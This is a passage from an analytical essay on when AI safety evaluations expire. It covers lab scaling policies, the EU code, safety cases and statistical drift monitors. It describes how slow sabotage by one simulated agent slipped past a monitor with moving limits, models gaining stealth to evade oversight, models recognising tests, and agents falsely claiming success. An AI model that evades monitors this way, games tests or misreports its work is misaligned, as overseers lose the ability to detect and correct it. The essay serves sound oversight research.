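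The information can also be older than the schedule suggests. The February text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) required a report to cover all models public at the time of publication. Version 3.4 lets the report describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to add recent changes at short notice. If the next report comes six months later, readers may by then be relying on information seven months old.

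Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the extra transparency but point out that the company still largely assesses itself. They also report that Anthropic rewrote the policy partly because, under the old version, declaring that a model had reached a threshold could trigger costly protections or a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. A developer that must stop when its safety margin runs out has the same kind of incentive to measure a large margin.

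### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI do now

Google DeepMind has also dropped its numerical testing intervals. In February 2025, its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* said the company intended to evaluate its most powerful models "regularly". The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, sets no testing interval. The company assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It then checks later versions for meaningful gains in capability, and repeats the full assessment if those gains could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

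Google DeepMind still uses a margin, in the form of what it calls alert thresholds. The company designs them to warn staff if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. To set one, staff estimate how fast capability will grow and when they will next test, but the framework sets no date for that test. They may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress makes the margin inadequate. They may also update a threshold if a model triggers an alert but they judge that it is still far from the critical level. That makes sense when the original threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the company move a threshold after a model has reached it.

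OpenAI's framework has no fixed interval either. It applies to new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. Examples include every new frontier model for external release, major changes such as allowing customers to fine-tune a model, and small updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. OpenAI uses automated tests to keep up with frequent releases and periodically checks those tests with deeper studies. It also monitors new elicitation methods and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". An expiry date would be the natural safeguard if each result is only a lower bound, but OpenAI relies on its staff to notice when that bound has changed.

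| Policy | Trigger based on progress or change | Trigger based on time | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold effective compute | Three months | Sixfold effective compute |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Fourfold effective compute | Six months of accumulated improvements | No fixed size; informal forecasts |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly more capable or riskier model | Risk Report every three to six months | No fixed size |
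| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Sixfold effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | New frontier model or material capability gain | No fixed interval | Alert thresholds |
| OpenAI, 2025 | New or changed deployment that could reach a threshold | No fixed interval | No fixed size |

### Trigger points and forecasts in the EU code

As companies have moved away from fixed test intervals, governments have introduced deadlines. Williams and Freund note that California's SB 53 requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. The European Commission's code of practice combines deadlines with triggers that developers set for themselves.

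Each developer that signs the code must write a safety framework that describes and justifies its "trigger points" for lighter evaluations, such as automated tests. The developer may define these points by time, training compute, stage of development, user access, computing power at the time of use, or the tools and other resources available to the model. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the code's full testing standards, but if the results are worrying, the developer must test more widely or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment.

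The code also requires forecasts. Developers divide risks into tiers, defined mainly by what a model can do, and include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. For each risk with such tiers, they estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but developers must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind it. In the formula above, this is an estimate of m × d, the time until the margin runs out.

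Developers must apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for possible capability gains after the assessment, weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, and the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The code doesn't set the size of the margin. If a developer can foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable, the developer must act before proceeding, even if the risk is acceptable today.

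A developer that deliberately changes a model in a way that requires an updated safety report must finish the full risk assessment and the new report before the change reaches the market. If something outside its control requires the update, such as a serious incident or a new finding that undermines an evaluation, the developer has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them.

The code's six-month deadline covers only a developer's most capable models, so an older model that people still use can drop out of the rule when the developer releases a stronger one. A developer can also skip the update if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the current model counts as similarly safe or safer for every identified risk.

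Exempting unchanged models weakens the main benefit of an expiry date, because a developer that has missed a change will think the exemption applies. A stricter rule would require some new testing before a developer could claim the exemption.

### How long a safety case should last

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It usually combines several results, which may expire at different times. In April 2026, the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case asked for a justified duration of validity. To provide one, the company would have to explain why the argument should hold for that long, not just set a review date.

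The margin formula shows what such an explanation might contain. Suppose a model could covertly undermine human control only if it had both stealth (the ability to get around basic oversight) and situational awareness (the ability to find and use facts about its own deployment). Suppose also that its stealth must double three times to reach the danger level, and its situational awareness once. If both abilities double every four months, and testing and response take two months, the stealth result stays valid for ten months and the situational awareness result for two.

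The safety case can last ten months because the model would need both abilities to cause harm. After the second month, though, the case depends entirely on the stealth result, and an error in that result would leave it without support. If either ability were enough to cause harm, the case would last only two months. A duration therefore has to reflect how the parts of the argument combine as well as how long each part lasts.

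Google DeepMind's framework, also from April 2026, allows the company to update safety cases in response to incidents and other monitoring after release. It also requires periodic assessments of misalignment risk once a model has enough stealth and situational awareness that the company can't rule out serious harm to human control. It sets no time limit on a safety case. Anthropic's 2025 policy did set one for a related kind of argument, requiring the company to review and re-approve its stronger safeguards at least once a year, but it gave no reason for choosing a year.

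### Numbers chosen by judgement

Critics can fairly say that these schedules look more scientific than they are. In 2024, one company's policy used a fourfold interval and another's a sixfold one. Anthropic lengthened its interval from three months to six to give testers more time, without arguing that AI progress had slowed. Under the formula, doubling the interval requires a larger margin, but Anthropic removed the fixed margin in the same revision. It said the science of evaluation couldn't yet support confident predictions about how large the margin should be.

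Defenders can reply that a number chosen by judgement is still useful, because outsiders can see whether a company has kept to it. Anthropic could report a three-day overrun only because it had set a deadline. Nobody could tell when a company had broken a promise to test "regularly". A fixed number also makes it harder to put off a test that might delay a release.

This is a good argument for having some deadline, but it doesn't show that any particular deadline is safe. A company could meet a six-month deadline every time and still discover a dangerous capability months late. To justify its deadline, the company would have to publish its estimates of the margin, growth rate and response time, and compare them with what later tests found. The EU code takes a step toward this by asking developers to explain their forecasts and consider how accurate past assessments have been.

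### When the test is too easy to measure a margin

The formula requires a measured margin, which a saturated test can't provide. Cybench is now saturated for Anthropic's recent models. Suppose the hardest tasks on a test are two doublings below the danger level. A model that fails most of them probably has a margin of more than two doublings, but one that solves them all has a margin of at most two and may already have passed the danger level. The only safe assumption is then a margin of zero, so under the formula a better test is needed immediately.

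Anthropic's policy on automated AI research shows how a test can lose its value in this way. Under the 2025 version, the company could rule out two higher capability thresholds by showing that a model couldn't do a wide range of software engineering tasks lasting two to eight hours. Once a model could do those tasks, Anthropic had to start testing for the thresholds themselves. The lower threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, is harder to turn into a set of test questions.

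In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that threshold, but said that ruling it out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". The decision depended on assessments that were "more subjective than we would like", so the company also published a report on the model's sabotage risk. Anthropic didn't attribute the problem to saturated tests in that statement. But a subjective judgement that a model is below a threshold doesn't show how far below it is, so it can't be used to calculate an expiry date.

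Harder tests can restore the measurement for a while. If none are available, a developer can assume that the model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required this whenever the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold. This cautious assumption doesn't remove the need for expiry dates, because the developer then relies on evidence that its safeguards work, and new attack methods can make that evidence outdated too.

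### Sudden jumps

A fixed retest date is safe only if capability grows no faster than the developer assumed. Suppose capability is two doublings below the danger level at the first test, and the developer expects one doubling every 7 months and schedules the next test for month 11. If the doubling time falls to 3 months just after the first test, capability reaches the danger level in month 6, five months before the next test.

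A trigger based on progress works better in this case. If the developer had promised to test after each doubling, the next test would have come in month 3, leaving the three months it needed for testing and response. Such a trigger works only if the measure of progress tracks the dangerous ability, because scores on general benchmarks might rise slowly while hacking skill rises fast.

A company's assessment of its models can change quickly, as OpenAI's did in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a few days of internal tests on Astra, a then-unreleased model, showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity. From these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could no longer rule out critical cyber capability, the highest level in its framework, which includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in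 many well-protected critical systems without human help. It is unclear from the announcement whether the ability appeared suddenly or had been growing before the tests revealed it. In either case, the warning came from testing a new model during development, and a retesting schedule that didn't account for new models could have missed it.

Anthropic recognised this limit when it dropped its fixed margin. In its 2024 review, it said rough predictions posed minimal risk as long as capabilities improved fairly smoothly as models grew, but quantitative predictions might become necessary later. A developer that wants to keep fixed dates can plan for the fastest growth it considers plausible and also re-test after any large gain. In the example, planning for a 3-month doubling time would move the next test from month 11 to month 3. If growth stayed at the slower rate, the developer would test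 almost four times as often as it needed to.

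## The view that statistical monitoring should decide when to re-test

On the third view, developers should use data from the deployed model to decide when to re-test. The operator can grade how the model handles a sample of its daily requests. Each grade is a small new test of the old claim under the current instructions, tools and users. When the grades give strong enough evidence against the claim, an alarm goes off and the developer repeats the evaluation. This monitoring can supply information that a developer lacks when planning for the fastest plausible growth, which often leads to re-testing when nothing has changed, or when waiting for a logged change, which may come too late.

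Such a monitor does not need a list of dependencies or a forecast of AI progress, because it responds to the failure rate whether a rise comes from a silent update, an undeclared dependency or a new group of hostile users. The operator can also choose the false alarm rate in advance and then calculate how long it will take to detect a change of a given size, whereas an expiry date comes with no such figures. Xie (2026) argues in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* that deployed language models need this kind of monitoring, and that an alarm may mean suspending earlier guarantees and rebuilding them.

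### Why a daily significance test fails

The simplest monitor would compare each day's failure rate with the rate from the evaluation and raise an alarm if the difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Even if nothing changes, this gives a false alarm on about one day in 20, or 18 a year. The chance of at least one false alarm in the first 30 days is 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%.

Repeated checks still produce too many false positives when each one pools all the data since launch. Medical statisticians faced the same problem when they checked the results of unfinished trials. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that testing accumulating data ten times, at a 5% threshold each time, raises the overall false-positive rate to nearly 20%. Keeping the overall rate at 5% across ten tests requires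 a threshold of 1.07% for each.

Statisticians can plan the number of looks at a trial's data because the trial ends, but a monitor may run indefinitely. Chu, Stinchcombe and White (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, studied the same problem in economics, where forecasters want to check a fitted model each time new data arrive. They pointed out that an ordinary test repeated in this way will eventually signal a break with probability one, even if none exists. The average of random data fluctuates around its true value, and its largest deviations, measured in standard errors, grow slowly without limit, so one eventually crosses any fixed threshold.

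Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated repeated testing with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A standard test with a 10% error rate kept to that rate when they applied it once. When they repeated it after every toss, the share of runs with a false alarm soon passed 10%. Dividing the 10% among the repeated tests limited the overall false-alarm rate to 10% again, but made the procedure much less sensitive, because the correction ignores the overlap between one test's data and the next.

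### Page's running score

The British statistician E. S. Page published a better method in 1954, for inspecting factory output. It is called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. The operator first describes two situations: f₀, the distribution of the data while the old result holds, and f₁, the distribution after a change worth detecting. A score S starts at zero, and each new observation x updates it:

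S(new) = max(0, S(old) + ln[f₁(x) / f₀(x)])

The alarm goes off when S reaches a threshold h.

Suppose an evaluation found 10 severe failures per 100,000 conversations, and the company wants to know if the rate triples to 30. A failure is three times as likely after the change, so each one adds ln 3, or about 1.10, to the score. A conversation without a failure is slightly less likely after the change, so it subtracts about 0.0002. About 5,500 conversations without a failure therefore cancel one failure. Failures come 10,000 conversations apart on average at the old rate, so the score keeps falling back to zero. If the rate triples, they come about 3,300 apart on average, so the score climbs.

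The reset at zero stops past good behaviour from hiding a change. Without it, a million conversations at the old rate would lower the score to about −90. If the rate then tripled, it would take about 700,000 more conversations just to bring the score back to zero.

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. To measure both, Page used the average number of items inspected before an alarm. When nothing is wrong, that number is the false alarm interval, and after a change it is the detection delay. *Beyond boundaries*, an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes the main result about this trade-off. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) explains that Lorden proved in 1971 that, for very long false alarm intervals, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay than CUSUM. If the required false alarm interval is γ, setting h = ln γ is enough, and

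detection delay ≈ ln γ / I

where I is the average information that each observation provides after the change. Statisticians call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence between f₁ and f₀. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the intuition: the alarm needs ln γ units of evidence, and each observation supplies I of them.

### Three hours or four months

In the example, I = 0.0003 × ln 3 − 0.9997 × 0.0002, or about 0.00013. If the company wants a false alarm interval of 10 million graded conversations, ln γ is 16.1, and detecting the change takes about 124,000 conversations. Over that period the company would see about 37 severe failures instead of the usual 12.

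| | One million graded a day | One thousand graded a day |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect a tripling | 3 hours | 124 days |
| Average time between false alarms | 10 days | 27 years |

Both companies might prefer one false alarm a year. For the large company, this adds about 40 minutes to the delay. For the small company, accepting more false alarms can't make up for a shortage of data. Its delay falls only from 124 days to 99, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the false alarm interval.

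When failures are this rare, the formula overestimates the necessary threshold and therefore the delay. With a threshold of 16.1, false alarms would be much rarer than one in 10 million conversations. A more exact approximation gives a threshold between 6 and 7 and a delay of roughly 45,000 conversations, which is about an hour for the large company and six weeks for the small one.

The size of the change affects detection time more than this refinement does. The simple formula gives about 417,000 conversations to detect a doubling from 10 to 20 failures per 100,000, but only about 11,500 to detect a tenfold rise. The small company would need more than a year to detect the doubling, so an annual re-test could easily find it first.

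A small company can detect changes sooner by choosing some of the prompts itself. Suppose the model fails on 5% of a fixed set of hostile prompts, and an update raises this to 15%. The rate has tripled, as before, but each answer now carries about 500 times as much information, and the formula gives a delay of about 230 prompts. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) presents a sequential test of this kind, with an adjustable tolerance for small changes. In trials on toxic language and translation quality, the test detected changes using hundreds of prompts. But a fixed set of prompts can't show that users have changed.

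### Methods that assume less

CUSUM works best when the operator knows both distributions, and *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) describes these assumptions as very strong. A wrong guess about f₁ can greatly delay the alarm. The score in the example climbs steadily only if failures come less than about 5,500 conversations apart, a rate above 18 per 100,000. If the rate rises from 10 to 15 and stays there, the score still tends to fall back to zero, and the alarm may not go off for a very long time.

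Economists usually have a fitted model but do not know what the coming break will look like. Chu and colleagues proposed two ways to monitor such a model for a break. The first tracks how far the model's coefficients move when it is re-estimated on new data, and the second adds up its forecast errors. Both keep the overall chance of a false alarm near a chosen level if the historical sample is large, but old data can delay detection. In simulations by Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000), estimates from a moving window of recent data compared favourably with estimates from the whole record when the break came late.

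Podkopaev and Ramdas start from the decision that the operator has to make. Many changes in the data do no harm, so they would raise an alarm only when the deployed model's error rate exceeds the original rate by more than a tolerance ε:

alarm when L(t) > U + ε

U is an upper confidence bound on the original error rate. L(t) is a lower confidence bound on the current error rate after t graded cases, built to stay valid however often the operator checks it. The measure of harm can be any quantity with a maximum and a minimum.

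In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then altered the images in several ways. Of these changes, only shifting the digits within the frame consistently reduced accuracy enough to trigger the alarm, though to a person it looks like the mildest. Classifying updates by apparent size in a change register would have given the wrong answer here, which is a reason to measure the effect directly.

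When the error rate drifts, L(t) reacts slowly because it tracks the average since monitoring began. If the failure rate is 10 per 100,000 for a year and then triples, the average stays below 20 for another year. The remedy is to start a new test at every observation and raise an alarm as soon as any one of the tests does. Lorden showed that if each test has at most a probability δ of ever giving a false alarm, the combined procedure runs for an average of at least 1/δ observations before giving one.

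### Betting against the old result

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, turned this idea of repeated fresh starts into a general method. Imagine a gambler who bets that the failure rate has risen. At each observation the gambler stakes one new pound and leaves all earlier winnings in play. If the rate hasn't risen, the bets are fair or worse, so the gambler's total M grows on average by no more than the new stakes. For any rule τ for deciding when to stop,

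E[M(τ)] ≤ E[τ]

An e-detector is any running score M with this property. If the alarm goes off when M reaches 10 million, the property implies that the average number of observations before a false alarm is at least 10 million. The argument doesn't require conversations to be independent or their scores to follow a known distribution. The operator only has to state what counts as no change, such as "the failure rate is at most 10 per 100,000".

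Shin and colleagues demonstrated the method on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They defined the old state as losing by an average of at least one point a game and looked for a change to winning by an average of more than one point. Their only other assumption was that no margin would exceed 80 points. They set the interval between false alarms to at least 1,000 games, which is more than ten regular seasons. The detector raised its alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

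Conformal test martingales also use bets, but they test whether the data stream as a whole still looks the same. Each new case gets a strangeness score, such as the size of the model's prediction error. Its p-value is roughly the fraction of all cases so far that are at least as strange. If the order of the cases carries no information, these p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A gambler who suspects a change bets that the p-values will be small, for example by multiplying their wealth by 1.5 − p each time. A p-value of 0.02 multiplies their wealth by 1.48, and twelve of those in a row turn £1 into about £110. If nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 100 times the starting amount is at most 1%.

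In an experiment in *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), the gamblers' wealth in these martingales started rising sharply soon after the change and reached about 10^70. But Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the method also raises alarms over harmless changes. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, deal with this by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new inputs. When they changed the mix of people in a US survey of medical spending without making the predictions less reliable, only the standard martingale raised an alarm. When the change was harmful, the weighted version needed about 116 cases to detect it, against 537 for one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. Those tests used tables and images, with a correct answer available for every case, which operators of language models rarely have.

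### Grades that arrive late or come out wrong

All the rules that track failures need someone to decide whether a conversation was a failure. If the possible failure is severe, that may take an expert several weeks. Podkopaev and Ramdas's guarantee still holds when grades arrive late in batches, but the alarm comes later. If grading takes a month, even a rule with a three-hour detection delay will raise the alarm about a month after the problem starts.

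AI graders are fast and cheap. At the prices in Li's *Who Drifted* (2026), grading a million items with a strong model costs about $1,560. But their errors matter a great deal when failures are rare. Suppose a grader catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of good conversations. In the main example, it would flag about 109 conversations per 100,000 before the change and about 127 after. The true failure rate triples, but the flagged rate rises by only a sixth, so the formula's detection delay grows from 124,000 conversations to about 1.1 million. Having people check the flagged conversations would remove most of the false flags, and would take about 1,100 checks a day at a million conversations a day.

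An operator can't rely on an AI agent to report its own failures. *CURA* (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, and 64 of their 71 failures on a standard set of tasks ended with a claim of success. The paper proposes a monitor that runs CUSUM within each task on signs such as effort and changes on the screen, with a threshold calibrated on successful runs. The monitor needs no grades while it runs. In one test it caught only 42% of failures, a median of 31 steps before the end, with a false alarm rate of 6.6%. Handing flagged runs to a stronger model rescued 23 of 70 failures. These were all failures to complete a task, which isn't the same as causing harm.

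An AI grader can also change, since it usually runs on another company's model. If scores fall, either the product has become worse or the grader has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these explanations with an anchor set of saved answers that people have already graded. The current grader re-scores one of these answers at regular intervals. Because the saved answers never change, any shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones must come from the grader. Li runs one betting process on the product's scores and another on this gap. If the second raises an alarm before the first, or within a set window after it, Li concludes that the grader changed.

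Li tested the method by simulating streams of 1,200 answers from a public set of rated chatbot responses and introducing a change after the 300th. With 200 anchors, one of which was re-scored at every fifth answer, the method identified a switch to a newer grading model in all 60 runs, with a median delay of 498 answers. When Li instead told the grader to be stricter, the method gave the right verdict in 110 of 120 runs with the widest window. A significance test repeated after every observation, which Li describes as standard industry practice, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs with no change.

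The method needs many anchors. With only 50, and one re-scored at every twentieth answer, it wrongly attributed a simulated change in the grader to the product in 48 of 60 runs. Even the version with more anchors caught only 41 of 60 real declines in the product. Li was also tracking average quality, which every answer provides some information about. To track severe failures, an anchor set would need many examples of them with reliable human grades, and it could still miss a change in how the grader handles a kind of failure missing from the set.

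### Seasons and slow sabotage

Traffic changes when students leave for the summer or office workers log off at weekends, so measured behaviour varies from week to week even when nothing has permanently changed. An operator can account for this by comparing each Monday with earlier Mondays, or by updating the baseline with recent data. But an updated baseline can shift along with a slow decline, so monitoring can miss it.

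Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, demonstrated both problems with five simulated agents built on GPT-4o-mini. The agents kept memories and learned by questioning one another, and the correct answers to ten of the 50 questions changed over time. A monitor with fixed limits raised repeated alarms as the agents learned, and basing the limits on the previous 200 rounds avoided most of them. The researchers then had one agent start giving a fixed phrase instead of its real answers, up to 75% of the time. The monitor with moving limits detected this change when it was phased in over 10 rounds. Over 800 rounds, the limits shifted with the readings, which mostly stayed inside them even as the other agents became less accurate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off.

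Helm and colleagues' monitor couldn't tell learning from sabotage because it measured how far behaviour had moved. Safety monitoring can partly avoid this problem by counting failures against a fixed limit from the original claim, such as "fewer than 20 per 100,000". Such a monitor doesn't react to harmless learning, and a slow decline can't move the limit. If the rate passes 20 every September because of a seasonal rise in hostile requests, the claim really is false every September. This approach depends on recognising failures, so the grading problem still applies.

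### Many categories, many alarms

A company may want separate monitors for weapons, hacking, self-harm and dozens of other subjects. If it runs 50 and each gives one false alarm a year, it will get about one a week. To keep the total at one a year, the company must raise each monitor's threshold by ln 50, or about 3.9, so that each gives one false alarm every 50 years. In the main example, a monitor would then need about 30,000 more conversations to detect a change.

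The more serious problem is that each monitor receives less data. The company that grades a thousand conversations a day gets only 20 on a subject that makes up 2% of traffic. Detecting a rise from 10 to 30 per 100,000 with the stricter threshold would then take more than 20 years.

A single monitor that pools all topics can miss a drop in quality confined to one of them. Li simulated a mild drop of this kind, and the pooled monitor never detected it, even with the strong grader checking 30% of the answers. Separate monitors for each topic did detect it at the same grading budgets, though not in every run. A company with little traffic therefore has to pick the few topics that matter most, or use chosen prompts for the rest.

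### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm shows that the data no longer fit the old claim, but not why. The cause could be the model, a tool, the users or the grader, and each calls for a different re-test. Running several monitors together helps narrow down the cause. Prinster and colleagues pair their main monitor with one that tracks only inputs. If both raise an alarm, the model is probably facing unfamiliar cases. If only the main one does, the right answers for familiar cases have probably changed. An operator of a language model could similarly monitor real traffic, a fixed set of prompts and a set of anchors. If failures rise in real traffic while answers to the fixed prompts and scores on the anchors stay the same, the users are the most likely cause.

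After that, the developer still needs a record of which results depend on the part that changed. Srivastava's register could provide that record, so monitoring works better as an addition to dependency tracking than as a replacement. The developer would use the register to find the right tests and the monitor to catch changes that nobody had logged.

The alarm also goes off only after some harm has been done. In the main example, about 37 severe failures happen first, about 25 more than would have happened at the old rate. A company may be able to tolerate that if the failures are mistaken refunds, but not if a single failure could help someone build a weapon. Failures of that kind may also be too rare or too well hidden for the company to count.

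## The view that the most serious changes can be neither scheduled nor seen

Sceptics of all three approaches argue that the worst changes would still get through. They accept that developers should log changes, set expiry dates and watch the running system, because this catches ordinary problems. Their first concern is failures that a monitor can't count. An expiry date also depends on a forecast, and forecasts tend to fail when something large changes. Even a fresh test helps only if the model behaves in it roughly as it does in use, and models increasingly recognise tests.

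### Why forecasts fail

The economists Michael Clements and David Hendry have studied failed forecasts since the 1990s. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) reviews this research and argues that a badly specified model by itself rarely makes forecasts fail. The usual cause is a structural break, especially a location shift, which is a lasting change in the average level of a series.

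Suppose an AI model's failures average 10 per 100,000 conversations, and the monthly figure typically varies by about 3. A forecaster who predicts 10 every month ignores whatever causes the variation, but the errors cancel out over time and don't grow, so it is clear how far to trust the forecast. If the average then rises to 30, the forecast will be about 20 too low every month. A forecaster who had explained all the variation around 10 would miss by about as much.

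Some refined models keep making the same mistake after a shift. Many economic models assume that a series returns to an equilibrium, for example by closing half the gap each month. If the series has moved to 30 and stays there, but the model still contains the old equilibrium of 10, it forecasts 30 − 0.5 × (30 − 10) = 20 every month until someone re-estimates it. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, notes that such models often produce large and systematic errors.

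*Imperfect Knowledge, Unpredictability and the Failures of Modern Macroeconomics* (Hendry, 2017) links unpredictability to what forecasters don't know about location shifts. Central banks learned this from the 2008 financial crisis. Hendry and Mizon (2012) point out that almost none of the structural models forecast the crisis and the recession that followed.

AI testing may face a similar problem. In its biological risk tests, Anthropic had expert teams work with Claude Mythos 5.2 and asked graders how long the same work would take without it. The graders estimated 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, according to figures quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model was below Anthropic's next threshold, but he expects some later model to bring a step change and isn't convinced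 that this kind of test would catch it in advance.

The comparison with economics is too pessimistic in one respect. Central banks get no notice of a banking crisis, but a developer knows when it is about to release a new model or add a new tool. It can test then, even if it can't predict the results. The comparison holds better for changes the developer doesn't make, such as a new way to attack an old model.

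### Adapting after the first miss

Clements and Hendry's *Forecasting with Breaks* separates breaks that happen after a forecast is made from breaks already in the data. Its remedies are for the second kind. The simplest is intercept correction, which adds the latest error to the next forecast. If a model forecast 10 and the outcome was 30, the forecaster adds 20 to the model's next forecast.

The correction also adds noise to the forecast, because the latest error contains ordinary noise as well as the shift. Let δ be the size of the shift and σ the standard deviation of the noise. After the shift, the average squared error is δ² + σ² without the correction and 2σ² with it. In the example, the correction reduces the average squared error from 409 to 18. If nothing had shifted, the correction would have doubled it from 9 to 18. *postshock* (2026), which describes software for forecasting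 after shocks, likewise summarises Clements and Hendry as finding that the correction reduces bias but may increase variance.

Forecasters also have to decide how much history to use. *SynForecast* (2026) added a sudden shift to artificial monthly series and compared three methods. A neural network that saw only the last 18 months was almost unaffected by older breaks but did badly when the break fell inside that window. A method that fitted the whole history lost a little accuracy when the break was at least six months old, but did far better than the other two when it was exactly six months old. Using recent data therefore isn't enough if some of it comes from before the break.

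For safety evaluations, this research suggests treating old results as suspect after an alarm or an incident and relying on a small new sample, even a noisy one, because averaging the new results with the old would hide the shift. A developer might also estimate the size of a shift from similar cases, as *postshock* does with other series that went through comparable shocks. For instance, the effect of giving earlier agents a browser could suggest what to expect when the next agent gets one.

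None of this prevents the first miss. Like an alarm, a quick correction comes too late for harms that a company can't repair.

### Acting on a relationship can break it

The American economist Robert Lucas described another way for a relationship to fail. In 1976, Lucas argued that a pattern in past data can disappear once a government bases policy on it, because people change their behaviour in response. Economists call this the Lucas critique. The standard example is the observation that unemployment was lower when inflation was higher. Suppose the true relationship is

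unemployment = 6% − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While everyone expects 2% inflation, unemployment falls from 6% to 5% in a year of 4% inflation, and the data show a reliable trade-off. If the government then holds inflation at 4% to keep unemployment down, workers and firms come to expect 4% and build it into wages and prices, and unemployment goes back to 6%. The original estimate was accurate only as long as nobody acted on it.

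Developers create the same problem when they train a model against a safety test. Suppose the score has two parts, one for general good behaviour and one for good behaviour that appears only on material resembling the test. Before training, the second part is zero, so a score of 80 means 80 points of general good behaviour. Training raises the score to 95, but only 5 of the 15 new points are general. Anyone who still reads the whole score as general good behaviour will think the model has improved three times as much as it has, and repeating the test won't reveal the mistake because the score will be 95 again.

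This can happen even if nobody trains on the test questions. A developer that tries twenty training methods and keeps the one with the best score partly selects for behaviour specific to the test. Models can also learn about tests from published descriptions. Cam (2026), in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, suggests filtering such details out of the training data of potentially dangerous models, but admits that the argument relies heavily on intuition and needs more experiments.

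Unlike a government, which can't hide a lasting policy from the people who live under it, a developer can keep one test away from both the training process and the staff who choose between versions. If the score on this hidden test rises much less than the score on the working test, much of the improvement may be specific to the working test. But each time the developer changes the model in response to the hidden test, that test becomes a little more like a working test, so the developer needs a supply of new hidden tests.

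### Three hundred million clean trials

Suppose a company wants to show that a catastrophic failure happens less than once in 100 million uses. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × p ≈ 3, so after n trials with no failures,

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 / n

This is why 300 clean trials support a claim of "below 1%", while a claim of "below one in 100 million" requires 300 million. One million clean trials would support a bound of only three per million, 300 times too high. If the true rate were one in 100 million, a million trials would have about a 1% chance of producing any failures, but a product with 10 million uses a day would fail once every ten days on average.

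Even 300 million trials might give a misleading answer, because a model ten times safer than the target would still have about a 26% chance of failing at least once. If it failed once, the company would need about 474 million trials in total to support the same claim.

For a large developer, an AI grader's mistakes are a bigger obstacle than money. Even a 0.1% rate of false flags across 300 million answers would leave 300,000 good answers for people to check. Grading all 300 million would cost about $470,000 at the price Li reported for a strong AI grader, although producing them would cost more. The trials would also have to include the circumstances that cause the failure, and a material change to the model would require new trials. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a June 2026 study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues accept that a simulation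 of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million.

Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling the situations where failure is likely and then correcting for the bias. Suppose the catastrophe can happen only in one kind of conversation, which makes up one in 10,000 uses. The company then needs to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 in those conversations, which takes 30,000 trials without a failure. This advantage disappears if the failure can also happen somewhere the testers didn't expect. Williams and colleagues add that the method would be insufficient if a model's new tools or abilities created risks that don't show up in old conversations.

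A company could also combine the model with a separate safeguard. If the model attempts something catastrophic in fewer than one in 10,000 uses, and the safeguard misses fewer than one in 10,000 of those attempts, the combined rate is below one in 100 million. Supporting each claim takes 30,000 trials without a failure. For the safeguard, each trial needs an attempt to catch, and at one attempt per 10,000 uses, collecting 30,000 real ones takes 300 million uses. Testers can write artificial attempts instead, but those may be easier to catch. If the safeguard misses 1% of real attempts, the combined rate could be about one in a million, a hundred times the target.

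The sceptics are therefore right that counting trials without a failure can't, in practice, establish that the failure rate is very low. A company that claims a very low rate needs some other reason to think the failure can't happen, such as the model having no access to the equipment it would need.

### Models that recognise tests

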